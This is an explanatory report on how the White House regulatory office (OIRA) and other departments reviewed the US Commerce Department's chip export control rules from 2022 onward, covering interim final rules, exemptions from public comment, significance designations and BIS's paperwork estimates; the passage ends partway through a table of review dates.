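# How the White House budget office reviewed the US chip export rules of 2022 to 2024

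## What are the chip export rules, and what does OIRA do with a draft rule?

Between October 2022 and December 2024, the United States restricted exports, mainly to China, of the chips used to train and run advanced AI systems and the machines used to make those chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, wrote the restrictions as amendments to the Export Administration Regulations, which govern "dual-use" goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. Under a 1993 presidential order, agencies must send their more consequential draft rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) before publishing them. OIRA is a small office within the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is part of the Executive Office of the President.

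The restrictions work through export licences, which the International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Controls* defines as government documents that authorise specific export transactions. Only 5 percent of exports need one, according to the federal guide *How to get an export license or permit*. For dual-use goods, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers the item's technical characteristics, destination, end use and end user. A company can apply for a licence and BIS may grant it, so a licence requirement is not a ban. The chip controls often come close to one, however, because BIS reviews most applications to send the restricted goods to China under a "presumption of denial", which the applicant must overcome with evidence. Officials explained this for *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit office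 of Congress.

### The rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covered chips and chipmaking equipment in a single rule in October 2022 (BIS, 2022). A year later it issued two rules on the same day, one revising the chip controls (BIS, 2023) and the other revising the equipment controls (BIS, 2023), and each responded to public comments. The revisions were meant partly to close gaps. Nvidia had designed chips for China that fell just below the 2022 thresholds, and BIS rewrote the thresholds to cover them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

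The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added more export controls with the December 2024 rule. At the same time, it added 140 names to the Entity List, a register of foreign companies and other parties that face additional licence requirements. The RIN in the table is the Regulation Identifier Number, the code the government uses to track a rulemaking.

| Rule and official title (long titles shortened) | RIN | Released | Published | In effect | What it controls |
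|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule: "Implementation of Additional Export Controls: Certain Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items" | 0694-AI94 | 7 Oct 2022 | 13 Oct 2022 | 7, 12 and 21 Oct 2022 | Requires licences for advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts bound for China, and for some work by US persons that supports advanced chipmaking there. |
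| October 2023 chip rule: "Implementation of Additional Export Controls: Certain Advanced Computing Items" | 0694-AI94 | 17 Oct 2023 | 25 Oct 2023 | 17 Nov 2023 | Revises and tightens the controls on advanced chips and the computers that contain them. |
| October 2023 equipment rule: "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items" | 0694-AJ23 | 17 Oct 2023 | 25 Oct 2023 | 17 Nov 2023 (one amendment: 1 Jan 2026) | Revises the controls on chipmaking equipment. |
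| December 2024 rule: "Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls" | 0694-AJ74 | 2 Dec 2024 | 5 Dec 2024 | 2 Dec 2024 | Adds controls on high-bandwidth memory, on more equipment and on certain products that foreign firms make with US technology. |
| Entity List rule: "Additions and Modifications to the Entity List" | 0694-AJ77 | 2 Dec 2024 | 5 Dec 2024 | 2 Dec 2024 | Adds 140 entities to the Entity List, modifies 14 entries and ends three firms' standing permission to receive certain goods without a licence. |

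BIS issued the October 2022 rule and the October 2023 chip rule under the same RIN, 0694-AI94, so anyone who looks up that number in OIRA's records also has to check the date to know which rule an entry covers.

The effective dates are also unusual. *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rule* (Kendler, 2022), given in October 2022 by Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary in charge, sets out the staggered dates for that month's rule. The equipment restrictions took effect on 7 October, the limits on US persons on 12 October, and the chip and supercomputer restrictions on 21 October. The first two dates came before the rule was published on 13 October in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The December 2024 rule took effect three days before publication. In 2023, by contrast, most of the changes took effect a month after BIS released them.

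BIS could move this fast because four of the five rules were interim final rules, which become binding without a prior proposal. The agency asks for comments when it issues such a rule and may revise it later, as BIS did in 2023. Under the usual procedure, called notice and comment, an agency publishes a proposal and considers the public's views before the rule becomes binding. Agencies typically allow at least 30 days for comments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*. The fifth rule, the Entity List rule, was a final rule from the outset.

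### How OIRA reviews a draft

Congress created OIRA in 1980 to reduce federal paperwork. Presidents later gave it power over rules. In 1981, Ronald Reagan ordered most agencies to submit their draft rules for review, and in 1993 Bill Clinton replaced that order with his own. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA)* (2025) puts OIRA's staff at the equivalent of 55 full-time employees in fiscal year 2023. They reviewed rules from across the government and had several other duties.

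President Clinton's *Executive Order #12866* still governs the process. It applies to "significant" regulatory actions. Whether an action is significant depends on its economic effect, conflict with other agencies' plans, budgetary impact and legal or policy novelty. An agency first sends OIRA a list of its planned rules and marks those it considers significant. OIRA then has 10 working days to designate others on the list as significant, and its administrator may waive review of any rule the agency marked.

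For each significant rule, the agency sends OIRA the draft text, an explanation of why the rule is needed, and an assessment of its costs and benefits. For rules with the largest economic effects, the agency must also quantify costs and benefits where feasible and compare alternatives. In an emergency, the agency must notify OIRA as soon as possible and meet these requirements as far as practicable.

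OIRA enters the draft rule in a public list that it updates daily, according to its *Regulatory Review Disclosure*. Each entry in *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) gives the agency, the RIN, the title, the stage of the rulemaking, the date OIRA received the draft and any legal deadline. The draft stays private. A chip company that watched the list could learn that BIS had submitted a rule and roughly what it covered, but not its technical thresholds.

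**Comments from other departments.** OIRA may circulate the draft to the rest of OMB, other White House offices and interested departments. Agency officials told GAO that OMB had asked the departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury to review drafts of the 2022 and 2023 chip rules. Former OIRA officials said in Communications Daily's *Path for FCC in the OIRA Review Process Seems Unclear and Cumbersome* (2025) that OIRA examines matters such as how well an agency has quantified the economic benefits. Other agencies and White House offices might comment on the substance of the policy, its legal merits and its fit with the president's agenda.

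Any member of the public may ask to meet OIRA about a draft rule under review. OIRA's *How To Guide for E.O. 12866 Meetings* describes a 30-minute call in which officials listen and may ask a clarifying question, but do not discuss what the draft contains. OIRA invites the agency that wrote the rule and publishes attendees' names and affiliations, along with any documents they submit. It may cancel the meeting if the review ends first. These meetings matter more for an interim final rule than for an ordinary one. OIRA often reviews an ordinary rule twice, as a proposal and again in final form, with public comment in between. An interim final rule has no proposal stage, so a meeting during the single review may be an exporter's only formal chance to speak before the rule takes effect, and the exporter must do so without having read the text.

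OIRA's review ends when OIRA clears the draft or returns it for further consideration, or when the agency withdraws it. Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules* lists two labels for a cleared draft, "consistent without change" and "consistent with change", and describes "consistent with change" as the most common outcome. That label covers both a corrected definition and a rewritten control, and it doesn't show whether OIRA, another department or the agency itself wanted the change. If OIRA returns a draft, its administrator must explain why in writing and cite the part of the order OIRA relies on.

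Once a rule is issued, the order also requires the agency to disclose the substantive changes it made after submitting the draft and to identify which of them OIRA suggested. OIRA must then release the documents it exchanged with the agency during the review.

### The time limit and the limits of OIRA's power

OIRA has 90 calendar days to review a draft rule, starting when the agency submits the draft and its supporting analysis. The limit falls to 45 days if OIRA has already reviewed the same information and the facts have not materially changed. OMB's director may approve one extension, in writing, of up to 30 days. The head of the agency may also request an extension, for which the order sets no maximum length. Short accounts often omit the agency head's extension. JD Supra's *Speeding Up Deregulation*, for example, gives the limit as 90 days plus a possible 30. The order sets no minimum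 review time, so OIRA may clear a draft within days of receiving it.

OIRA's main power over a draft rule is that it can hold up publication. An agency may not issue a draft under review until OIRA waives the review, completes it without asking for further consideration, or lets the 90-day limit pass without returning the draft. Read literally, this means an agency could publish once the 90 days ran out if OIRA had not returned the draft. The Congressional Research Service describes a stricter norm, in which the agency generally needs OIRA's approval to proceed. OMB guidance also bars substantive changes to a final rule after the review ends, Communications Daily reported.

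OIRA cannot write or issue a rule itself. The order leaves each agency's legal authority intact, and BIS's authority for the chip rules comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). If OIRA wants different wording, it has to persuade BIS to adopt it or return the draft. It also cannot impose a settlement when departments disagree. If the OIRA administrator cannot resolve a dispute, it goes to the President, or to the Vice President acting at the President's request. Only the director of OMB, the head of the issuing agency or the head of another agency with a significant interest may refer it. A chipmaker cannot, and it also cannot sue over a breach of the order, which creates no rights enforceable in court.

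### Disputes over individual licences

News about chip exports often concerns license review, a separate process in which departments argue over whether one company may make one sale. It is easy to confuse with OIRA review because both involve several departments, have a 90-day limit and can end with the President. Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (Clinton, 1995), established the present form of license review, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* contains the current version.

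BIS has nine days to check an application and, where appropriate, refer it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. They have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and BIS treats silence as consent. If the departments disagree, the application climbs a ladder:

1. The **Operating Committee** hears the case first. Its chair, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints, considers the recommendations and decides without a vote. The regulations allow 14 days for this, though the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Operating Committee (OC)* gives 14 days as the average.
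2. Any department that objects has five days to appeal to the **Advisory Committee on Export Policy**, where officials at assistant-secretary level decide by majority vote within 11 days.
3. The head of a dissenting department then has five days to appeal to the **Export Administration Review Board**. The Secretary of Commerce chairs it, the other voting members are also heads of departments, and it too decides by majority within 11 days.
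4. A department head who loses there has five days to appeal to **the President**.

Added up, these stages take exactly 90 days, although the clock stops for certain delays, such as checks on a foreign buyer.

OMB, Homeland Security, Justice and the Treasury have no seats on any of these bodies, although the bodies may invite other departments to take part. OIRA review involves no vote. More importantly, a licence decision applies existing rules to one application, whereas OIRA reviews the text that will bind every exporter. Clinton's 1995 order allows the Review Board to consider "such other export control matters as may be appropriate", so cabinet members could discuss a draft rule there, but the order does not require a rule to wait for the Board's vote.

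The Entity List has features of both licensing and rulemaking. An interagency group, the End-User Review Committee, decides which names go on it. According to GAO, its members are Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Under the regulations as CustomsMobile reproduces them, the committee votes on each proposal, and a member that disagrees with the result may appeal to the Advisory Committee, then to the Review Board and finally to the President. The 140 additions of December 2024 therefore fall under a system of votes and appeals much like the one for licences, even though BIS published them as a rule.

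## Why could BIS enforce the rules before hearing public comments?

Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how federal agencies make decisions, normally requires an agency to seek public comment on a proposed rule and then wait at least 30 days after publishing the final text before it takes effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) skipped both steps for its October 2022 rule. In the rule's preamble, the explanatory text before the legal amendments, BIS cited two exemptions and treated each as sufficient by itself.

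### The two exemptions

The first reason is section 1762 of ECRA (50 U.S.C. 4821), which exempts functions that officials exercise under ECRA from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. The exemption covers the Act's requirements for rulemaking, hearings and licensing (sections 553 to 559) and its provisions on judicial review (sections 701 to 706).

This exemption applies whenever BIS acts under ECRA, and it requires neither urgency nor any finding by BIS. It also blocks the most common legal challenge to a federal rule. A chipmaker that thought BIS had ignored evidence could not ask a court to strike down the rule as "arbitrary" or "capricious", because that test is in section 706. It could still argue that BIS had violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers under ECRA, but those claims are harder to win.

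The two exceptions in Section 1762 concern enforcement proceedings, not rulemaking. The section requires advance notice only to Congress. The President must notify one Senate committee and one House committee of proposed amendments to the Export Administration Regulations and explain the reasons for them.

The second ground is the Administrative Procedure Act's own exemption, in section 553(a)(1), for rules that involve "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States". Executive Order 12866 has a separate exception with similar wording. The Act's exemption is narrower than section 1762 because it still allows judicial review. If BIS had relied on it alone, a company could have argued in court that restricting commercial chip sales was not a foreign affairs function. BIS would have had a good answer, since it justified the controls by citing China's use of advanced computing to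 design nuclear weapons and missiles.

BIS did not say why it added the second ground. It may have wanted a fallback, because Section 1762 covers only functions under ECRA, and BIS also cited the Trade Sanctions Reform and Export Enhancement Act of 2000 as authority for any part of the rule to which that act applied.

BIS repeated both grounds almost word for word in its October 2023 chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In its equipment rule of the same day, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), it cited only section 1762, which is enough on its own. That section also covers the December 2024 rule, because BIS issued that rule under ECRA too.

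An agency without such an exemption can still skip notice and comment if it finds "good cause", meaning that the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It must publish its reasons, and a court can review them. BIS did not need to make this finding, because the good-cause test is part of section 553, which did not apply. BIS wrote at length about urgency to explain its policy, but it never had to prove the urgency in court.

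The Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires agencies to analyse how their rules affect small firms, but generally only when the law also requires them to publish a proposal. BIS stated in all three rules of 2022 and 2023 that no law required a proposal, and that it had therefore prepared no analysis. It did estimate the paperwork. It expected the October 2022 rule to generate 1,700 more licence applications a year, and reported a year later that the actual number had been lower. The estimate leaves out what firms spent on working out whether they needed a licence. One commenter warned BIS that many small and medium-sized firms would not know whether they were complying, or would give up legitimate exports out of caution.

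Congress had exempted export controls from these procedures long before 2018. According to a book from the National Academies Press, the Export Administration Act of 1979 was the only major export control statute that shielded the Commerce Department from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act. But in that law's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* provision in the U.S. Code, Congress also wrote that it expected Commerce to issue controls as proposals "to the extent practicable", with a meaningful chance to comment before they took effect. If a control had to take effect immediately, Commerce was to take comments afterwards and then reissue the rule in final form. Section 1762 contains neither expectation. BIS still asked for comments on the chip rules, and it noted in the 2023 equipment rule that it was doing so "anyway", although the law did not require it.

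### The route that includes public comment

ECRA does provide for public comment in one place, Section 1758 (50 U.S.C. 4817). That section requires the President to set up a process in which several departments identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Commerce then restricts their export. In FindLaw's copy of the text, the departments must consider what other countries are developing and how controls would affect development in the United States, and the process must "include a notice and comment period".

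Section 1762 does not cancel that requirement, because it lifts only the duties in the Administrative Procedure Act, and this comment period comes from ECRA. To avoid the comment period, BIS had to keep the October 2022 rule outside section 1758 and rely on its other powers under ECRA.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in the part of the preamble on chipmaking equipment that it would not use section 1758 because of "the urgent need for this rule to counter China's actions". It gave a similar reason for using an interim final rule to control chips, citing "immediate concerns" about China's intent and ability to use them in ways that threatened US security.

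BIS might not have been able to move quickly under section 1758. The section allows "interim controls", such as a notice to a particular company that it needs a licence, but only for technology that the departments have already identified. Identifying it includes a comment period and can be slow. In 2020, two years after ECRA became law, BIS was still asking the public how it should define a foundational technology.

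### The timetable

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS releases the rule. The equipment controls take effect. |
| 12 October 2022 | The limits on US persons take effect. |
| 13 October 2022 | The rule appears in the Federal Register, with comments due in 60 days. |
| 21 October 2022 | The chip and supercomputer controls take effect. |
| 7 December 2022 | BIS moves the comment deadline from 12 December to 31 January. |
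| 18 January 2023 | BIS publishes a rule extending the controls to Macau. |
| 31 January 2023 | The comment period ends. |
| 17 October 2023 | BIS releases its replies to the comments, together with two revised rules. |
| 17 November 2023 | Most of the revisions take effect. |

The equipment controls had been in force for 66 days at the first comment deadline and for 116 days at the second. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the deadline in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), saying that commenters needed more time to study the rule and could benefit from the agency's public briefings. Companies still had to obey the rule in the meantime. BIS also applied the controls to Macau before the comment period had ended. It replied to the comments more than a year after the first controls took effect.

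In 2023 companies had a month's notice of most changes, but comments were not due until 18 December, a month after those changes took effect. BIS called this a 30-day delay, counting from the day it released the rules. The Administrative Procedure Act counts from publication, which came on 25 October, only 23 days before the changes took effect. That would have been too short if the Act's ordinary 30-day minimum had applied.

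The December 2024 rule took effect at once, but BIS gave companies about four weeks, until 31 December, to comply with some of its provisions.

BIS also gave particular groups of companies extra time. In October 2022 it let goods already in transit continue without a new licence, provided the export was complete by early November. It also issued a temporary general licence, which companies could use without applying. Until 7 April 2023, this let firms not headquartered in China or certain other countries keep assembling and testing controlled chips in China for customers elsewhere. In 2023 BIS created another, valid until the end of 2025, to give toolmakers from the United States and allied countries that bought parts made in China time to find other suppliers or apply for individual licences. Delaying the rules for everyone would also have helped these firms, but it would have given Chinese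 buyers the same extra time.

### Industry's objection and BIS's answer

Companies complained that they had to comply with the rules before they had time to understand them. GAO's December 2024 audit, which covered the three rules of 2022 and 2023, is the best summary of their complaints. GAO analysed BIS's summaries of 145 public comments and interviewed representatives of four chip companies and two industry associations, as well as an outside lawyer whom companies had hired.

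This evidence shows what kinds of problems companies had, but not how common they were. GAO chose its interviewees by criteria such as whether they made a restricted product or had commented on the rules, so they were not a random sample. The figure of 145 probably counts separate points rather than letters, because BIS received only 43 relevant submissions on the October 2022 rule. BIS broke these submissions down by topic, and reported 78 topics in the chip rule and 63 in the equipment rule.

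GAO sorted the complaints into ten categories, including too little time to implement the rules. Some firms stopped exporting until they could work out what the rules meant. Companies said that if BIS had proposed the rules first, they could have studied the text and warned BIS of unintended consequences before they had to comply. Interviewees disagreed about which of the ten problems was the most serious. Some thought BIS had become better at dealing with the problems but suggested that it return to issuing proposed rules.

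The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) main answer is that advance notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile. One commenter had asked for longer delays before such rules took effect. BIS replied in the 2023 chip rule that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given buyers in China time to acquire key equipment for making advanced chips and to stockpile parts for future supercomputers. The same argument applies to notice and comment, because buyers would have learned from a proposed rule which products BIS planned to restrict while they could still buy them legally.

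The stockpiling argument is plausible, especially for equipment that a factory can use for years. But BIS did not estimate how much Chinese firms would have bought, and GAO did not test the claim. GAO's web summary of the audit, *Export Controls* (2024), states that early enforcement was meant to prevent stockpiling, while the full report attributes that explanation to BIS. The risk of stockpiling is also a weaker reason to skip the proposal stage when BIS wants to clarify a definition or relax a control, since buyers gain little by acting early.

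One commenter also said BIS had long sought outside advice before publishing its rules and should go back to doing so. BIS replied that the commenter might be thinking of an earlier reform in which the State Department transferred items to Commerce's control. The two departments had generally published those changes as proposals, but there was less urgency because the State Department already restricted the items. BIS said that before that reform it had issued the "vast majority" of its rules without a proposal. It added that ECRA allowed it to impose controls in this way, and that it still published proposals for some rules under section 1758.

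The comments on the October 2022 rule show what BIS missed by not asking first:

- **Chip performance.** The rule measured a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, but a commenter pointed out that BIS had not defined an "operation" and that the industry had no consistent definition. BIS agreed that the measure was ambiguous and replaced it.
- **Tungsten equipment.** A commenter thought one control on machines that deposit tungsten was a mistake, because chipmakers had used such machines for more than two decades to make older kinds of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed the control after finding that its wording could unintentionally cover equipment for older chips.
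- **Cobalt plating.** A commenter noted that BIS had restricted equipment for electroplating but not for "electroless" plating, an alternative way to deposit cobalt. BIS added it, so in this case a comment made the controls stricter.

BIS had consulted its technical advisory committees, which include industry representatives, before it issued the 2022 rule, but these problems remained. The tungsten wording stayed in force for more than 13 months before the correction took effect. BIS acknowledged that earlier consultation can reduce unintended consequences, and said it had used an interim final rule partly so that it could fix such problems later. That approach protects against stockpiling, but exporters have to deal with any mistakes until BIS corrects them.

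BIS officials told GAO that the bureau might keep issuing updates as interim final rules, because this let it act on security concerns while still collecting comments. BIS answered some of the comments on the October 2023 rules in an April 2024 update, but it was still reviewing the rest in October 2024, ten months after the comment deadline.

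## Were the rules "significant", and did that decide whether OIRA reviewed them?

In the October 2022 rule, BIS cited the foreign-affairs argument both to skip notice and comment and to state that the rule was not a "significant regulatory action" under Executive Order 12866. The order requires agencies to submit only their significant rules to OIRA for review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Rulemaking Process*. OMB still asked other departments to review a draft of the October 2022 rule, and a year later BIS described both of its revisions to the same controls as significant.

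### What "significant" means

Section 3(f) of the order, in the Federal Register's *Regulatory Planning and Review* (1993), covers any action likely to result in a rule that may:

1. affect the economy by at least $100 million a year, or do material harm to the economy as a whole or to one sector, to jobs, competition or productivity, to health, safety or the environment, or to state, local or tribal governments;
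2. seriously conflict with what another agency is doing or planning;
3. materially alter the budgetary effect of entitlements, grants, user fees or loan programmes, or the rights and obligations of people who receive them; or
4. raise novel legal or policy issues.

Officials call rules in the first class "economically significant", although the order never defines that term, as Public Citizen's *regulations flowchart* points out.

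President Biden raised the threshold to $200 million in April 2023 through Executive Order 14094, and told OIRA to adjust it every three years for changes in GDP. He also narrowed the fourth class, so that a rule raising legal or policy issues counted only if OIRA's administrator specifically authorised review in that case. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and OIRA's 2026 list of pending reviews again gives the threshold as $100 million. The October 2022 rule and the 2026 rules therefore fell under the 1993 wording, and the rules of October 2023 and December 2024 fell under Biden's.

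A rule's class determines how much analysis the agency must give OIRA. Any significant rule needs a basic assessment of costs and benefits, and an economically significant one also needs figures and a comparison of alternatives. A rule that is not significant needs none of this analysis, and the agency can publish it without OIRA's clearance. The agency proposes the class, but OIRA makes the final decision, according to the Center for Effective Government.

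### BIS's argument in 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security said the October 2022 rule was not significant because it concerned a "military or foreign affairs function", citing section 3(d)(2) of the order. That section is part of the order's definition of a "rule" and lists documents the definition excludes. An excluded document cannot be a significant regulatory action, however large its effects.

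But section 3(d)(2) has two exceptions, and BIS quoted neither. Procurement regulations and "regulations involving the import or export of non-defense articles and ..." remain subject to the order even if they involve foreign affairs. The Administrative Procedure Act has no such exception for export rules, so an export rule that involves foreign affairs can be exempt from notice and comment but still subject to OIRA review. BIS's claim therefore depends on whether chips and chipmaking machines are "non-defense articles".

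US export law would normally treat the chips and chipmaking machines as non-defense articles. The Arms Export Control Act lets the President designate "defense articles" by placing them on the United States Munitions List, which the State Department administers. BIS added the chips and machines to a separate list, which it uses to control dual-use goods. It acknowledged in the preamble that chipmaking equipment serves communications, health care and transportation. If a possible military use were enough to make something a defense article, the exception for non-defense articles would cover very little of what BIS regulates for security reasons.

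BIS's later actions also count against its reading. It designated both October 2023 rules as significant, although they revised the same controls for the same military reasons. OIRA's 2026 list of pending reviews also includes a BIS rule on exports of drones, which are dual-use goods too.

BIS's position has some merit. The order does not define "non-defense articles" or refer to the Munitions List, so BIS could argue that the term depends on how the buyer will use the goods. BIS had justified the controls by pointing to China's military programmes, and it argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which joins civilian research to defence production, made it hard to tell which purchases were civilian.

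Part of the rule also went beyond ordinary exports by requiring US persons to get a licence before servicing certain machines in China, even machines not otherwise subject to US export regulations. BIS could argue that this part restricted conduct rather than exports, although the exception covers services too. OIRA's administrator could also have used section 3(d)(4), which allows exemptions for other categories of rules, but BIS did not cite it.

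The case against BIS is stronger. Its reading requires "defense" to mean something different in the order than in the rest of export law, and BIS did not repeat the argument in its October 2023 rules. No exporter could have challenged BIS's reading in court, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

Even so, OMB had other departments review the draft, officials told GAO. OIRA may have conducted a formal review in 2022 despite what BIS later published, or OMB may have circulated the draft as ordinary White House coordination, which does not require a rule to be designated significant. The difference affects what the public can learn, because the order requires disclosure of changes made during review only for the rules it covers.

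### The designations compared

BIS states whether each rule is significant under the heading "Rulemaking Requirements", just before the regulatory text. The Federal Register's online records have a separate label, taken from the Unified Agenda, the government's twice-yearly list of rules in progress. The table shows both, along with BIS's estimate of how many extra licence applications it would receive.

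| Rule | RIN | BIS's statement in the rule | Label in the online record | Extra applications a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule | 0694-AI94 | Not significant, under section 3(d)(2) | Other Significant | 1,700 |
| October 2023 chip rule | 0694-AI94 | "Designated" significant | Other Significant (shared RIN) | 200, plus 3,000 notifications |
| October 2023 equipment rule | 0694-AJ23 | "Designated" significant | Other Significant | No figure; BIS expected the overall burden to fall |
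| December 2024 rule | 0694-AJ74 | "Has not been determined to be" significant | Substantive, Nonsignificant | 75 |

The statement and the label conflict only for the October 2022 rule. The label in the online record for the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) rule comes from the spring 2025 issue of the agenda, published more than two years after the rule. The title in that issue ends in "Updates to the Controls and Corrections", a phrase that is not in the 2022 rule's title but resembles the end of the October 2023 chip rule's title. The label belongs to the RIN, which both rules share, so it probably describes a later stage of the rulemaking. It is weak evidence that OIRA considered the October 2022 rule significant at the time. The record also has a yes-or-no field for significance, set to "true", which could mislead anyone who searches for significant rules without reading the text.

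The Bureau of Industry and Security's equipment rule was labeled "Other Significant", which means it was significant but not "economically significant", the most costly class. The label is therefore consistent with the text.

The December 2024 designation is harder to explain. The record for the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule matches the rule's text, so there is no sign of a clerical error. BIS had called the October 2023 equipment rule significant even though it predicted that the rule would reduce the burden on exporters, while the December 2024 rule added several new controls and was designated not significant. Biden's changes to the order applied to both rules, so the higher threshold does not explain the difference.

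President Biden's change to the fourth class of significant rules might explain the designation. Under it, a rule could raise major policy issues and still not be significant if OIRA's administrator did not authorise review. The phrase "has not been determined to be" significant fits that explanation, though BIS gave no reason. The designation meant that BIS did not need OIRA's clearance. OMB could still have circulated the draft, as it did in 2022, but GAO's audit covered only the earlier rules, so it does not show whether OMB did.

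### What BIS counted

BIS reported no cost-benefit analysis under "Rulemaking Requirements" in any of the four rules. In the equipment rule (Federal Register, 2023), it noted that presidential orders direct agencies to "assess all costs and benefits", but gave no figure for either. It repeated this language in the October 2023 chip rule and the December 2024 rule. Because the two 2023 rules were significant, BIS had to give OIRA at least a basic assessment of each. By its own reading of the order, it did not have to give one for the October 2022 rule.

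The numbers BIS did publish were estimates under a different law, the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires agencies to estimate how long people will spend on government forms. In 2022 BIS expected 1,700 more licence applications a year at 29.4 minutes each, or about 833 hours in total. That is less than half of one full-time employee's working year. BIS expected only 80 of the applications to come from three of the main chipmaking provisions: 50 from the new equipment controls, 25 from restrictions on supplying certain Chinese factories and toolmakers, and five from the limits on US persons.

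This method counts the cost of applying for a licence but leaves out the sales a company loses if BIS refuses. BIS reviewed most of these applications under a presumption of denial, yet the estimate would include only half an hour of paperwork for a company that lost a large order. It also omits sales that companies never pursued and sales that went to foreign competitors. One commenter told BIS that the rule affected tens of millions of components, software products and other items, each of which someone had to analyse or mark. BIS did not estimate the benefits to national security either, which would be hard to express in dollars.

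The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept this estimate in 2023, although it had received fewer applications than it predicted. A low number does not show that the rule's costs were low, since a company that expects a refusal may not apply. BIS accepted this reasoning in January 2026, when it relaxed its policy on some chips. It predicted 100 more applications a year because companies are more likely to apply without a presumption of denial.

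The later estimates are similarly narrow. For the October 2023 chip rule, BIS expected the 3,000 notifications to take 950 hours a year. For the December 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) expected 75 applications and about 930 notifications and reports, which would take roughly 118 hours in total based on its own estimates of the time per filing.

Commenters had asked BIS to look at the wider economy. One said that a proper economic analysis of the October 2022 rule would need information from industry, and BIS agreed that this information was important. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that the rule would damage American companies and that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace theirs. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that put US companies at a disadvantage, and it narrowed some provisions, but it did not estimate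 the damage.

Such an estimate could have changed the rule's class. A rule is economically significant if it materially harms a sector or competition, even if no one can show an effect of $100 million. BIS warned in 2022 that the controls might disrupt companies' supply chains. Without an estimate, readers of the published rules cannot tell whether the rules were economically significant.

### Whether the rules were "major"

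The Congressional Review Act of 1996 has a separate test for "major" rules. Agencies must send their rules to Congress and GAO, and OIRA's administrator decides which are major. A rule is major if it is likely to have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, cause a major increase in costs or prices, or significantly harm competition, employment, investment, productivity, innovation or the ability of US companies to compete with foreign ones. Congress wrote the $100 million figure into the statute, so Biden's order did not change it. The ECRA exemption does not cover the chapter of the U.S. Code that contains the Congressional Review Act, so the duty to submit rules still applies.

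BIS did not report in any of the four rules that OIRA had found it major, and the effective dates also suggest that OIRA had not. A major rule generally cannot take effect until 60 days after Congress receives it or the Federal Register publishes it, whichever is later. Each of the four rules was at least partly in force within 23 days of publication. An agency can avoid the delay by finding good cause and giving its reasons in the rule, but BIS included no such finding in its statements.

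OIRA could reasonably have decided otherwise. Commenters' main economic complaint, that US companies would lose business to foreign rivals, closely matches one of the Act's criteria. But the Act bars courts from reviewing these determinations, so companies could not sue to overturn OIRA's decision.

### The 2026 rules

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its licensing policy for exports to China of Nvidia's H200 chip and comparable or less powerful products. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) stated that the rule was significant under section 3(f) but did not specify which of the four classes applied. It did not use section 3(d)(2).

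BIS did claim that the H200 rule was exempt from a different order, Executive Order 14192, because the rule's main direct benefit was to national security. Trump signed that order in January 2025, and it tells agencies to identify at least ten existing rules for repeal whenever they issue a new one. It excludes national security rules without making an exception for exports, so the claim is easier to defend than the one BIS made in 2022. BIS again published only a paperwork estimate. It put the extra burden at 28.3 hours a year, but 100 applications at its stated 29.7 minutes each would take 49.5 hours.

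In November 2026 BIS issued an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips. It requires a licence to supply chips to data centres anywhere in the world that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS also imposed licence requirements on advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and repealed most of the worldwide licensing system it had introduced in January 2025.

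When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it did not say whether the rule was significant. The rule would seem to meet the fourth test in section 3(f), which covers any novel legal or policy issue, because it is a new kind of control that affects so many countries. BIS described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. If that is accurate, the Treasury and the council had settled much of the content before BIS could have sent OIRA a draft.

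## How did each rule move through review, and where did departments disagree?

BIS began work on the October 2022 rule about six months before releasing it. A year later, OIRA cleared each of the two follow-up rules in less than ten days. The table lists the known dates for the chip rules, a draft that probably became a set of corrections, and a 2026 draft that BIS never issued. Web searches turned up no OIRA dates for the October 2022 and December 2024 rules, but OIRA may still have reviewed either one.

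| Draft | Reached OIRA | Review ended | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule | Not found | Not found | 7 Oct 2022 |
| October 2023 equipment rule | Posted 4 Oct 2023 | Cleared 13 Oct 2023 | 17 Oct 2023 |
| October 2023 chip rule | 10 Oct 2023 | Cleared 16 or 17 Oct 2023 | 17 Oct 2023 |
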